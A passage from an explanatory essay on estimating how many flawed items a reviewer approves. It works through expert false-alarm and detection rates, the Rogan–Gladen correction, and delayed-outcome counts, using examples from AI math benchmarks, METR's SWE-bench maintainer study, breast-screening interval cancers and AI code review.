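Even so, the 22 failures are not a count of reviewer misses. Three of the four systems were *harnesses*, which Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, describes as automated systems that have one chatbot's answers checked by another. When a harness submitted a solution, it was therefore a little like a reviewer approving it. However, several solutions were openly marked as incomplete, and a reviewer that forwards such work has not approved it as sound.

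The line between minor and major revisions was hard to draw, and some referees asked for guidance. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge repairing the gap. The revision was minor if the referee was so confident of a suitable repair that nobody would need to review it, and major otherwise. This gives referees a practical question to answer, whereas a word like "serious" would leave each of them to set their own standard. The five mathematicians who disagreed about problem 1051 could have asked whether they would need to see the missing argument.

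The test does not remove every disagreement. One solution to a problem about *matroids*, structures that generalise independence in algebra, relied on a supposed fact that does not appear in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution. The board rejected it. Either verdict would have counted as a fail, so the disagreement did not affect the number of passes.

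Whether an approved proof counts as a reviewer's miss can depend on the grading policy. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two written policies that treat omissions differently. Under the policy for olympiad solutions, leaving out a non-trivial argument that the proof needs is a substantial error, even if the intended strategy is clear. Under the policy for First Proof solutions, the same omission is minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a coherent route to it, and the grader has found no reason why that route would fail.

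First Proof changed its scoring for the third round, in October 2026. The verdict of "minor revisions" had covered both correct proofs with poor citations and proofs with small mathematical errors. About 30 referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations (First Proof, 2026).

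The third round also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, and a declined problem scored zero. To simplify, suppose every right answer scores 1 and every wrong one −1. A system with a probability *p* of being right then averages 2*p* − 1 if it answers, which is better than declining only when *p* is above one half. If wrong answers scored zero, answering would never score worse than declining.

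Evaluators need to treat declined problems separately when they calculate error rates. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five of ten problems, solved three, and submitted flawed solutions to the other two. The flawed share of its submissions was therefore 2 in 5, compared with 3 in 10 for GPT-6 Astra, though this difference means little with so few problems.

### Telling the experts what the item is for

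The 50 technically correct answers that missed the point of an Erdős problem had sound reasoning, and many were trivial. Most of the confusion came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's website explains which meanings it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations, so it often used a different meaning. In other cases, the website or Erdős had miscopied a problem or left out a condition, which made the problem too easy.

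Problem 75 shows how hard such a flaw can be to find. Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution to the problem as the website stated it. Outside experts then pointed out that this was not the problem Erdős had intended. The website had copied it accurately from one of his papers, but the paper itself misstated it. Checking the proof or comparing the question with its source would not have revealed the error.

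A proof assistant would not have helped either. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of checking. The proof assistant checks that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original, because a mistranslated statement can still be provable.

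The same kind of flaw can occur in ordinary work. Suppose a company asks a planner to delete the records of inactive customers, and the planner writes a program that deletes everyone who has not logged in for a year. The program runs correctly and has a backup. An expert who sees only the program may approve it, however skilled they are at programming, while one who knows that some customers pay for a service they seldom log in to will reject it.

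The experts need a written account of what the item is supposed to achieve, including any definitions and conditions that the request left out. Someone who knows the purpose should write it before anyone has seen the item, so that it isn't influenced by the interpretation of the request used in the item. Similarly, in First Proof, each problem's author wrote a statement before the tests describing the main strategy of the human proof, what was new about it, and how difficult the problem was.

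Such a statement can also keep an expert from expecting too much. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality holds. Its authors had proved the inequality for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they explained in their statement that proving it for all values up to one third might be as hard as fully resolving a nearly 40-year-old conjecture. One AI system proved the inequality for certain fractions and showed that it fails at every value between one third and one, except one half. All three referees asked only for minor revisions. A judge who expected a complete answer might have rejected the solution as unfinished.

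For Guth's geometry problem, one system proved a weaker theorem than the one he had set. The referees rejected it, which they could do because the problem stated exactly what the solution had to prove. Where the request is less exact, the evaluator can ask the experts to judge separately whether each item serves its purpose and whether its reasoning is sound. Someone who relies on the approvals needs to know about both kinds of flaw. Reporting them separately also shows what to fix, since a clearer request might have prevented many of the 50 misdirected answers without any change to Aletheia or its verifier.

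## Correcting for the experts' own errors

Even specialists with plenty of time and a clear brief make mistakes. An expert who rejects a sound item raises the estimate of the reviewer's misses by adding one that never happened, while an expert who passes a flawed item lowers the estimate by leaving out a real miss.

### Why the two errors rarely cancel

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the experts reject, and the *detection rate* is the share of flawed items that they reject. (Medical researchers call the detection rate *sensitivity*, and they call one minus the false-alarm rate *specificity*.)

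In the illustrative case, suppose experts with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% judge all 875 approvals. They reject 18 of the 20 misses and about 17 of the 855 sound items. The evaluator would report that 35 approvals, or 4.0%, were flawed, when the true figure is 2.3%. The experts err on 10% of flawed items and only 2% of sound ones, but they see more than 40 times as many sound items. The two errors would cancel only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.2%.

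The rule for combining several experts' verdicts affects both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose that two experts each have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and that their mistakes are independent. If one expert's rejection is enough to reject an item, the pair's detection rate rises to 96%, but its false-alarm rate nearly doubles, to about 4%. If both experts must reject the item, the rates fall to 64% and 0.04%. The same two experts would estimate the flawed share of approvals at 6.1% under the first rule and 1.5% under the second.

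### A study that measured false alarms

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems' capabilities, published a study that estimated its experts' false-alarm rate. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source software projects. An AI model writes a code change, or *patch*, to resolve each issue, and an automated grader runs tests on it. The researchers wanted to know how many passing patches would satisfy a project's *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes to merge into its code. The grader acted as the reviewer, and the maintainers were the held-out experts.

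Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 patches that five AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason: the patch did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

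The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style. METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests, because their usual automated checks could not run on old versions of the code. This may have made them trust the code more, which would lower their detection rate.

Averaged over the five models, the share of issues resolved was 34.9 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the grader. METR had also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%). To correct for this, METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 68%, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. Even after this adjustment, it concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

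The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for the scikit-learn project to 43 for pytest. Two maintainers judged the scikit-learn patches and one judged the pytest patches, so part of the difference may come from how strict each maintainer was, which a single false-alarm rate for the whole panel can't correct for.

METR also had to assume that the maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the grader's tests. As a check, the maintainers read 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This supports the assumption, although METR had not picked those patches at random.

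### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Dividing by 68% is a special case of a more general formula. Let *q* be the true flawed share of the items that the experts judge, *d* their detection rate and *f* their false-alarm rate. They reject a share *d* of the flawed items and a share *f* of the sound ones, so the share they reject overall, *s*, is

*s* = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*),

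or in words,

true flawed share = (observed rejection share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan–Gladen correction* and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

If the experts catch every flaw, *d* is 1 and the formula simplifies to

1 − *q* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*).

The equation sets the sound share equal to the experts' acceptance rate for the items under study divided by their acceptance rate for sound items. METR did this division, using 68% as the acceptance rate for sound items. Its adjustment therefore assumes that the maintainers never accept a flawed patch.

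Suppose maintainers reject 66% of a set of patches and have a false-alarm rate of 32%. If they catch every flaw, the share of patches that are flawed is (66 − 32)/(100 − 32), or 50%. If they catch only 90% of flaws, the share is (66 − 32)/(90 − 32), or about 59%, because some of the patches they accepted are also flawed. At a detection rate of 80%, it is about 71%. At a detection rate below 66%, the formula gives a share above 100%, so a rate that low can't be right if the other two figures are.

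The same calculation works on the study's real results. The two gaps of 34.9 and 24.2 points imply that, on average, the grader passed patches for about 58% of issues and the maintainers accepted patches for about 23%. The maintainers therefore rejected about 61% of the patches that the grader had passed. After correction, the share of the grader's approvals that were flawed is 42% if the maintainers detect every flawed patch and 49% if they detect 90% of them.

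These corrected figures are less precise than the raw ones. Dividing by 0.68 enlarges any sampling error in the rejection share by almost half. The 68% is also an estimate, based on only 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 81%. In the example with 34% acceptance, the flawed share would be 36% at the low end of that interval and 58% at the high end. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

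The problem is worse when flaws are rare. In the illustrative case, the experts reject 4.0% of approvals, and the correct false-alarm rate of 2% gives the correct flawed share of 2.3%. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 1% would give 3.4%, and assuming 3% would give 1.2%. Any assumed rate above 4% would give a negative share. The correction can therefore work well on a benchmark where half of the approvals are flawed but be nearly useless for a good reviewer, whose approvals are rarely flawed.

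### Whether merged changes are sound

The false-alarm rate of 32% is correct only if all 47 merged patches were sound. But a merged patch is one that a reviewer approved, and reviewers sometimes approve flawed work. Suppose that 10% of the merged patches were flawed and that the maintainers caught all of these. Their false-alarm rate would then be 24%, and the flawed share in the example would rise from 50% to 55%.

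All the merged patches passed the automated grader, but so did the AI patches that the maintainers refused. The maintainers also estimated separately how far each patch had progressed towards something they could merge, which is better evidence. They put about 85% of the merged patches at 80% or more. This suggests that few of those patches had serious faults, though it leaves some doubt about the remaining 15%.

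Other problems would make 32% too low an estimate of the false-alarm rate for AI patches, and the corrected flawed share would then be too high. The merged patches are part of each project's public history, so a maintainer may have recognised one and accepted it for that reason. Maintainers may also object more often to sound patches written by AI than to sound patches written by humans, because models have their own stylistic habits.

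### Whether taste counts as a flaw

METR attributes part of the disagreement over merged patches to subjectivity. Of those patches, the maintainers rejected 32% but rated only about 15% as below the 80% mark, so they often requested changes to work they considered nearly finished. When METR repeated the analysis with the 80% mark as the passing standard, the false-alarm rate fell by more than half. The models' scores were still only about half those the grader gave, so subjectivity alone does not explain the gap.

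Whether taste should count depends on who relies on the approvals. A project that will maintain the code for years has good reason to refuse a working patch that is hard to read, but someone who needs a program to run once does not. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tries to count the mistakes in published AI papers, includes only errors with a clear right or wrong answer, such as incorrect formulas and contradictions, and leaves out novelty, clarity and quality of writing. Human experts could then judge whether 316 of the mistakes that an AI system had identified were real.

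When a verdict depends heavily on judgement, a second opinion can be too noisy to serve as the truth. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. An evaluator who treated the second committee's verdicts as the truth would conclude that half of the first committee's acceptances were misses. Treating the first committee's verdicts as the truth would lead to much the same conclusion about the second.

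Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 scientific papers. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct, and rated its significance only if it was. The significance scale had three levels, with typos and matters of style as examples of the middle one. Experts who re-judge approvals could also decide whether a flaw is real before rating its significance. The evaluator could then use a single set of verdicts to count misses with and without matters of taste. The experts need to rate their objections to known-sound items in the same way, because a false-alarm rate that includes objections to style can't correct a count that leaves them out.

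### When experts pass flawed items

The METR study included no patches that the researchers knew to be flawed in ways the tests had missed, so it could not measure detection. A mathematics benchmark, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), suggests how low detection can be. It contains hundreds of difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. Each item is a problem with its reference answer, and a flaw in an item can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong.

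Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, then arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found "errors requiring correction" in about 1 problem in 20. Random sampling was the right approach, and the figure looked reassuring. Besiroglu and colleagues compared it to the error rates of other major benchmarks and planned further expert review to reduce it.

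In 2026 Epoch AI re-examined the benchmark with the help of AI. A notice dated 11 May on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid and said it would complete a thorough human review before publishing new scores. On 12 June it released the corrected benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the changelog on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

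The 5% and 42% figures may not count exactly the same kind of error. The 2024 announcement refers to errors that required correction, the May 2026 notice to fatal errors, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter published with the corrected version, to "small but critical errors". All three phrases suggest mistakes that make a problem or its answer unusable, rather than untidy wording. However, Epoch AI did not break down either figure by type of error in these announcements.

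The collection also changed between the two counts. The problems in Tier 4, the most difficult tier, were added after the 2024 review, and others may have been too. Tier 4 does not explain the increase, though, because 38% of its problems needed correction or removal, compared with 43% in the other tiers. The announcement also does not give the size of the 2024 subsample, so the figure of 1 in 20 could have a wide margin of error.

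If 42% of the problems had been flawed all along, and the second reviewers had raised no false alarms, their detection rate would have been 5/42, or about 12%. If only half of the errors found in 2026 were comparable to those the second reviewers were looking for, the rate would have been about 24%. One likely reason the rate was so low is that checking a problem takes a lot of work. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and a reviewer who only follows the author's solution may accept a mistaken step that they would have caught by solving the problem independently.

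AI models' scores provide some support for the corrections. Epoch AI reports that all models scored higher on the new version, as they should if errors in the old reference answers had caused correct solutions to be marked wrong. The ranking of the models stayed similar. This evidence is not fully independent, because an AI-assisted audit is likely to catch reference answers that disagree with the AI's and to miss errors that the AI shares. The audit found far more errors than the human second reviews had, but 42% could still be an undercount.

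A similar project shows how much the figure depends on what counts as a flaw. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from many academic subjects. Outside experts checked the questions, AI models attempted them, and an internal panel of experts weighed the results. The team accepted 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the team lacked the knowledge to settle the matter. The flawed share was therefore between 46%, if all the uncertain questions were sound, and 73%, if all of them were flawed.

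These counts include questions where only the written explanation of the answer was faulty, which does not affect a model's score. The models' results give a rough estimate of how many questions had more serious problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer the team had corrected, and by 9.95 points on the whole benchmark. The unchanged questions should contribute nothing to the gain, so the corrected ones must make up about 26% of the benchmark (9.95/38.0). The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models.

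Letting experts answer "uncertain" also helps when counting misses. If they have to give a yes-or-no verdict on every item, their guesses add false alarms and overlooked flaws that the evaluator can't identify afterwards. With the uncertain category, the evaluator can report a range for the number of misses, from counting none of the uncertain items as flaws to counting all of them.

### Adding items with known verdicts

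An evaluator can measure both kinds of expert error by mixing known-good and known-bad items into the sampled approvals that the experts judge. The experts should not be able to tell which items were added.

A known-good item needs more evidence than a single approval. It could be a program that has run for years without trouble, or a problem for which several people have independently reached the same answer. The best known-bad items are ones the reviewer approved that later turned out to be flawed, because they resemble the misses the evaluator is trying to count. Planted errors that are obvious would make the detection rate look too high. The problems Epoch AI corrected could supply both kinds of item, since the old version of each is known to be flawed and the new version has passed a closer check. The experts should then see only one version of each problem.

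Suppose the evaluator adds 100 known-good and 50 known-bad items to a random sample of 200 approvals. The experts reject 2 of the known-good items, 45 of the known-bad items and 8 of the approvals. Their false-alarm rate is then 2%, their detection rate is 90%, and they reject 4% of the approvals. After correction, the estimated share of approvals that are flawed is (4 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 2.3%.

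However, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.2% to 7%, so false alarms could account for all eight rejected approvals. Across that interval, the corrected flawed share ranges from zero to 4.2%. Across the detection rate's interval, 78% to 97%, the share ranges only from 2.1% to 2.6%.

Reducing the uncertainty about false alarms could take hundreds more known-good items. It is usually less work to have a second expert try to confirm the defect stated for each rejected item, for instance by running the code or working through a counterexample, and here there are only 55 rejected items. The known items should also go through this step, so that the measured rates describe the whole procedure.

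Suppose the second expert clears both known-good items and four of the eight approvals, and confirms the defects in the other four approvals and all 45 known-bad items. No known-good item now counts as flawed. With no false alarms in 100 sound items, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, but a crash that anyone can reproduce is strong evidence of a defect by itself. If the evaluator takes the false-alarm rate as zero, the estimated flawed share is the 2% of approvals with confirmed defects (4/200) divided by the detection rate.

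The measured detection rate of 90% is probably too high, because somebody has already found the flaw in every known-bad item, while the remaining misses may include flaws that nobody has noticed. Methods that infer detection rates from agreement between several judges do not need known-bad items, but they rely on assumptions of their own. The evaluator should therefore report the estimate for a range of detection rates.

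| Detection rate (illustrative) | Flawed share of approvals | Misses among 875 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | about 18 |
| 90% (measured on known-bad items) | 2.2% | about 19 |
| 70% | 2.9% | 25 |
| 50% | 4.0% | 35 |
| 12% (one reading of the FrontierMath figures) | 16.7% | about 146 |

The estimate in each row also has sampling error, because it depends on only four confirmed misses. At a detection rate of 90%, the 95% interval for the flawed share runs from 0.6% to 5.6%.

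To calculate the miss rate, the evaluator also has to correct the experts' verdicts on the items the reviewer rejected. This requires a separate set of known items that the reviewer rejected, because experts will probably find it easier to spot flaws that the reviewer also noticed.

A team may be able to decide from the table without knowing the exact detection rate. If it can tolerate a flawed share of 5%, the estimate is acceptable as long as its experts catch at least 40% of the flaws. If it can tolerate only 2.5%, the experts need to catch at least 80%.

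## Using delayed outcomes as the verdict

If experts catch only half of the flaws, the count omits the other half, and the evaluator may never learn how many were missed. Later events can reveal some of the flaws that experts overlook. If an approved program deletes customers' records because of a fault in its code, the reviewer missed a flaw, whether or not any expert would have spotted it. But these events take time to happen, they have many causes, and some flaws never lead to one.

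### Setting up the count

The evaluator decides which event counts as a failure before the reviewer approves anything. The definition should be specific, such as "the on-call team traced an outage or a loss of data to the change within twelve months." People will argue over the meaning of a vaguer one, such as "the change caused problems," once they know whose change is in trouble. The definition should also set the follow-up window, which should be the same for every item. The window has to be long enough for most flaws to surface, but a longer one also includes more failures with other causes.

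For each approval, the evaluator records the date, the exact version approved and the information the reviewer had. The evaluator needs the full list of approvals to calculate a failure rate, and the original material to work out later what the reviewer could have noticed. The evaluator also records when each item was in use, because a program retired after a week has had little chance to fail.

Failures often appear in records kept by someone else. In a Spanish breast screening study, *Tumor phenotype and breast density in distinct categories of interval cancer*, researchers merged the screening programmes' data with cancer registries and hospital discharge records to find cancers that other clinics had diagnosed. A software team might need to search outage reports, customer complaints and security notices for missed failures.

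The evaluator then traces each failure back to an approved item and checks whether the flaw was there at approval. If a program failed only because another team later changed a service it relied on, the failure is not a miss. If the flaw was there but nothing in the reviewer's material pointed to it, the approval was still a miss, though more careful reading would not have prevented it. The evaluator records such misses separately from the rest to learn whether the reviewer needs more care or more information.

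The misses found this way give an estimate of the share of approved items that are flawed. Rejected items have no outcome, so the miss rate still depends on experts' verdicts on those items.

### Unfinished follow-up

Many approvals will still be inside the window when someone wants an answer. If an item has not failed yet, the evaluator does not know whether it will, and statisticians call its follow-up *censored*. Counting these items as sound makes the reviewer look too good.

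In the illustrative case, suppose that 8 of the 875 approved items have failed after six months. That is only 0.9% of approvals. However, older batches with complete follow-up show that 40% of eventual failures usually surface within six months. The correction is

estimated eventual failures = failures so far / share that usually surfaces by then,

which gives 8/0.4, or 20 failures, and a flawed share of 2.3%. The estimate is rough. Even if the 40% is exactly right, chance affects which flaws surface early, and 8 early failures are compatible with anything from 11 to 35 eventual ones (a 95% interval).

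If the items have been in use for different lengths of time, the evaluator averages the share of failures expected to have surfaced over all the items. Suppose 475 approvals have been in use for a year, by which time 70% of failures usually surface, and the other 400 for six months, by which time 40% do. The average is (475 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.4)/875, or 56%, so 11 failures so far would again imply about 20 in total.

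All of this assumes that flaws surface as quickly as they used to. A new planner might make fewer mistakes that crash a program at once and more that matter only under rare conditions. If 40% of failures used to surface within six months but only 20% of the new planner's do, 8 early failures imply 40 misses, and an evaluator who still divides by 40% will report 20. The evaluator can't detect this error from the six-month total alone, because 20 misses at the old rate would also produce 8 early failures.

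The timing of the early failures is a weak check on whether the new flaws surface more slowly. Suppose older batches produced half of their six-month failures in the first three months, while the new batch produced only two of its eight then. Even if the timing hadn't changed, two or fewer of eight would fall in the first three months about one time in seven. Until some of the new planner's batches have completed the window, the evaluator can only report a range, which here is 20 to 40 misses if between 20% and 40% of misses surface within six months.

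Even the older batches show only the failures that occurred while someone was still watching, so "eventual failures" leaves out flaws that surface later or never surface.

### Interval cancers

Breast screening has the most developed version of this method. Women in a screening programme have a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), usually every two years, and radiologists either clear them or recall them for further tests. An *interval cancer* is a cancer diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one. Most programmes that screen every two years report between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens, according to Houssami and Hunter's 2017 overview, *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*.

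*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports the timing of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme.

| Months since the clear mammogram | Cancers diagnosed | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | 14 | 12% |
| 7 to 12 | 30 | 37% |
| 13 to 18 | 36 | 67% |
| 19 to 24 | 39 | 100% |

A programme that stopped counting after a year would have found little more than a third of these cancers. The number found in each half-year was still rising at the end of the second year, when counting stops only because the next screening is due.

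The pace at which interval cancers appear also varies between programmes, so a correction based on one programme can be badly wrong for another. Houssami and Hunter report that the Swedish county of Norrbotten had 5.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens in the first year and 5.6 in the second, so 48% of the two-year total appeared in the first year. In Ireland the rates were 5.8 and 13.4, so only 30% did. Applying the Swedish share to Ireland's first year would have predicted about 12 interval cancers per 10,000 screens over two years, but the actual figure was 19.2. Some of the gap may come from differences in how completely each programme traced its cancers.

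### Separating missed tumours from new ones

An interval cancer may have started to grow after the screening, so it is not necessarily a miss. Radiologists check by re-examining the screening mammogram. They call the cancer *missed* if it was clearly visible there, and a *true* interval cancer if it was not visible there but shows on the mammogram taken at diagnosis. Cancers with *minimal signs* left faint marks on the screening mammogram that would not necessarily have justified a recall. A few cancers are *occult*, which means they don't show even on the mammogram taken at diagnosis. Across the studies that Houssami and Hunter reviewed, about 20% to 25% of interval cancers were missed.

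Hindsight makes this classification difficult. A radiologist who knows where the tumour later appeared can find a faint shadow there that nobody would have acted on at the time. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study in which some radiologists knew they were looking at interval cancers, while others read the same mammograms mixed in with their routine work. The informed radiologists classified more of the mammograms as positive.

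Subelack and colleagues mixed the mammograms of the 119 cancers with 90 normal ones. Three radiologists read them all separately, without knowing where any tumour was, and then discussed each mammogram that at least one of them had found suspicious. They would have investigated 37 of the cancers (31%) further, and the researchers classed these as potentially missed.

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which three radiologists had all the later images and the tumour's exact location. They found that 8 of 46 interval cancers (17%) had been obvious on the earlier images. Another 10 had shown subtle signs at the cancer site that the radiologists considered significant, and counting these as missed would raise the share to 39%. The Norwegian figure of 17% is well below the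 Swiss one because the definition was stricter, although hindsight should have pushed it higher. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the missed share ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on the method.

Researchers can limit hindsight bias by collecting a verdict before revealing the outcome. The radiologists in the Spanish study gave a provisional classification from the screening mammogram alone and saw the diagnostic images only afterwards. In an earlier Norwegian trial, *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first read 110 cleared examinations without knowing the outcome. All five found nothing suspicious in 53, which the researchers counted as correctly cleared. The radiologists discussed only the other 57 at a meeting, where they could see what had happened later. They therefore could not use the outcome to reclassify a mammogram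 as a miss if all five had just cleared it.

Software evaluators could copy this. They would give experts the failed change along with changes that worked, show them only the information the reviewer had, and record their verdicts before telling them that any change had failed.

A longer follow-up window finds more failures, but a smaller share of the later ones may be misses. Houssami and Hunter include a Dutch study of 800 interval cancers in which radiologists classified 31% of those from the first year as missed, compared with 19% of those from the second. The classification results from one year therefore can't be applied to the other.

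Tracing should also identify the step that went wrong. Of the 37 potentially missed cancers in the Swiss study, 15 were in women whom doctors had examined further at the time, sometimes with a biopsy, without finding cancer. The people reading those women's mammograms had flagged a possible problem, and the error came later.

Some missed tumours grow slowly and are found at the next screening, so the programme records them as detected cancers, not interval cancers. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* notes that up to half of interval and screen-detected cancers show a visible mark on the previous mammogram, although this includes minor, benign-looking marks. Researchers in the Netherlands therefore also re-read the earlier mammograms of women whose cancer was found in a later round, in *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis*.

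### The MASAI trial

The largest test of AI-supported mammography screening to use interval cancers as an outcome is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, AI software in the trial's AI group gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results for about 106,000 women, half of whom had standard double reading.

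| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not show that AI support reduced interval cancers. The researchers aimed to establish a weaker claim, that the rate with AI support was no more than 20% higher, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly met that standard.

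Because the trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading, new tumours should have been about equally common in both groups. The difference in later-diagnosed cancers between the groups therefore estimates the difference in misses, without the need to classify each cancer as new or missed.

Because interval cancers include new tumours as well as missed ones, a trial can rule out a large rise in interval cancers without ruling out a large rise in misses. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. If 20% to 25% of the 93 were missed, as in earlier studies, the standard group had about 21 misses, so 11 fewer interval cancers could mean half as many misses. By the same reasoning, the 18% increase at the upper limit would mean about 17 more interval cancers, or 80% more misses. Such a rise in misses is unlikely, since screening with AI support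 also found more cancers.

The sensitivity figures count every interval cancer as one that screening failed to catch, which gives miss rates of 19.5% with AI support and 26.2% without. The true miss rates are probably lower if most interval cancers are new tumours, but counting slow-growing cancers that were missed and then found at the next screening would raise them.

### Reverts and fixes after a merge

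Software teams can follow far more items than a screening programme can, but what should count as a failure is less clear. The easiest event to count is a *revert*, a change that undoes an earlier one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied reverts at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in merged *pull requests*, proposed code changes that have become part of the product.

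By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments on fewer pull requests.

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, though it should have risen if this lighter human review had let many more flaws through. He and colleagues estimate that AI use increased each developer's reverts 1.4-fold and total pull requests 1.8-fold. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality, because these measures cover only a short period and don't capture defects, incidents or harder maintenance.

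A revert rate depends on how many merged changes are flawed and how often people notice a flaw and revert the change. Suppose 2% of changes are flawed and engineers revert half of those. If the flawed share doubles to 4% and busier engineers revert only a quarter, the revert rate stays at 1%. The number of pull requests per reviewer at this company roughly doubled, so people may well have noticed a smaller share of the flaws.

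Engineers may also have repaired flawed changes without reverting them. Bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6-fold, faster than any other type measured. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

Growth in output also distorts the revert share. A revert in April may undo a change from January, when fewer changes were merged, but the calculation divides April's reverts by April's larger total of merges. Following each month's merges for the same length of time would avoid this. The study found that pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written were about six percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This measures how often AI-written pull requests undid earlier changes, so it does not show that AI-written changes were less likely to need reverting.

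He and colleagues also checked whether the author of a change opened a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within seven days of the merge. Such fixes followed AI-written changes 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes. But new-feature requests, which a defect should not cause, also followed 4.8 points more often, which suggests that the authors were busier. Comparing feature requests was a sensible control, but follow-up fixes are too common to work well as a measure of failure, because one followed about 45% of all changes within a week. The researchers also had no data on which files each fix touched.

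A stronger count would include only later fixes and reverts that altered the same lines as the original change. A person could then check a random sample of them to see how many repaired a defect.

### Replaying past incidents

Some companies have tested AI reviewers on known failures. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes one such test at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring other companies' computer systems. Datadog's engineers reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review each one. They then asked the people who had handled those incidents whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes for more than 10 incidents, about 22% of those examined, which implies a total of around 50.

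All of these pull requests had passed review, so the test estimates how many known misses another reviewer would have caught. The result probably overstates how well Codex does. OpenAI sells Codex, and the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so they could read a vague warning as a precise one. OpenAI also doesn't report how often Codex gave similar warnings about harmless changes. If Codex did so for one harmless change in five, a 22% success rate would be weak evidence that it can tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

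Anthropic ran a similar analysis on its own code and estimates, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), that automated review by its model Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company doesn't give the number of incidents or a false-alarm rate alongside this estimate.

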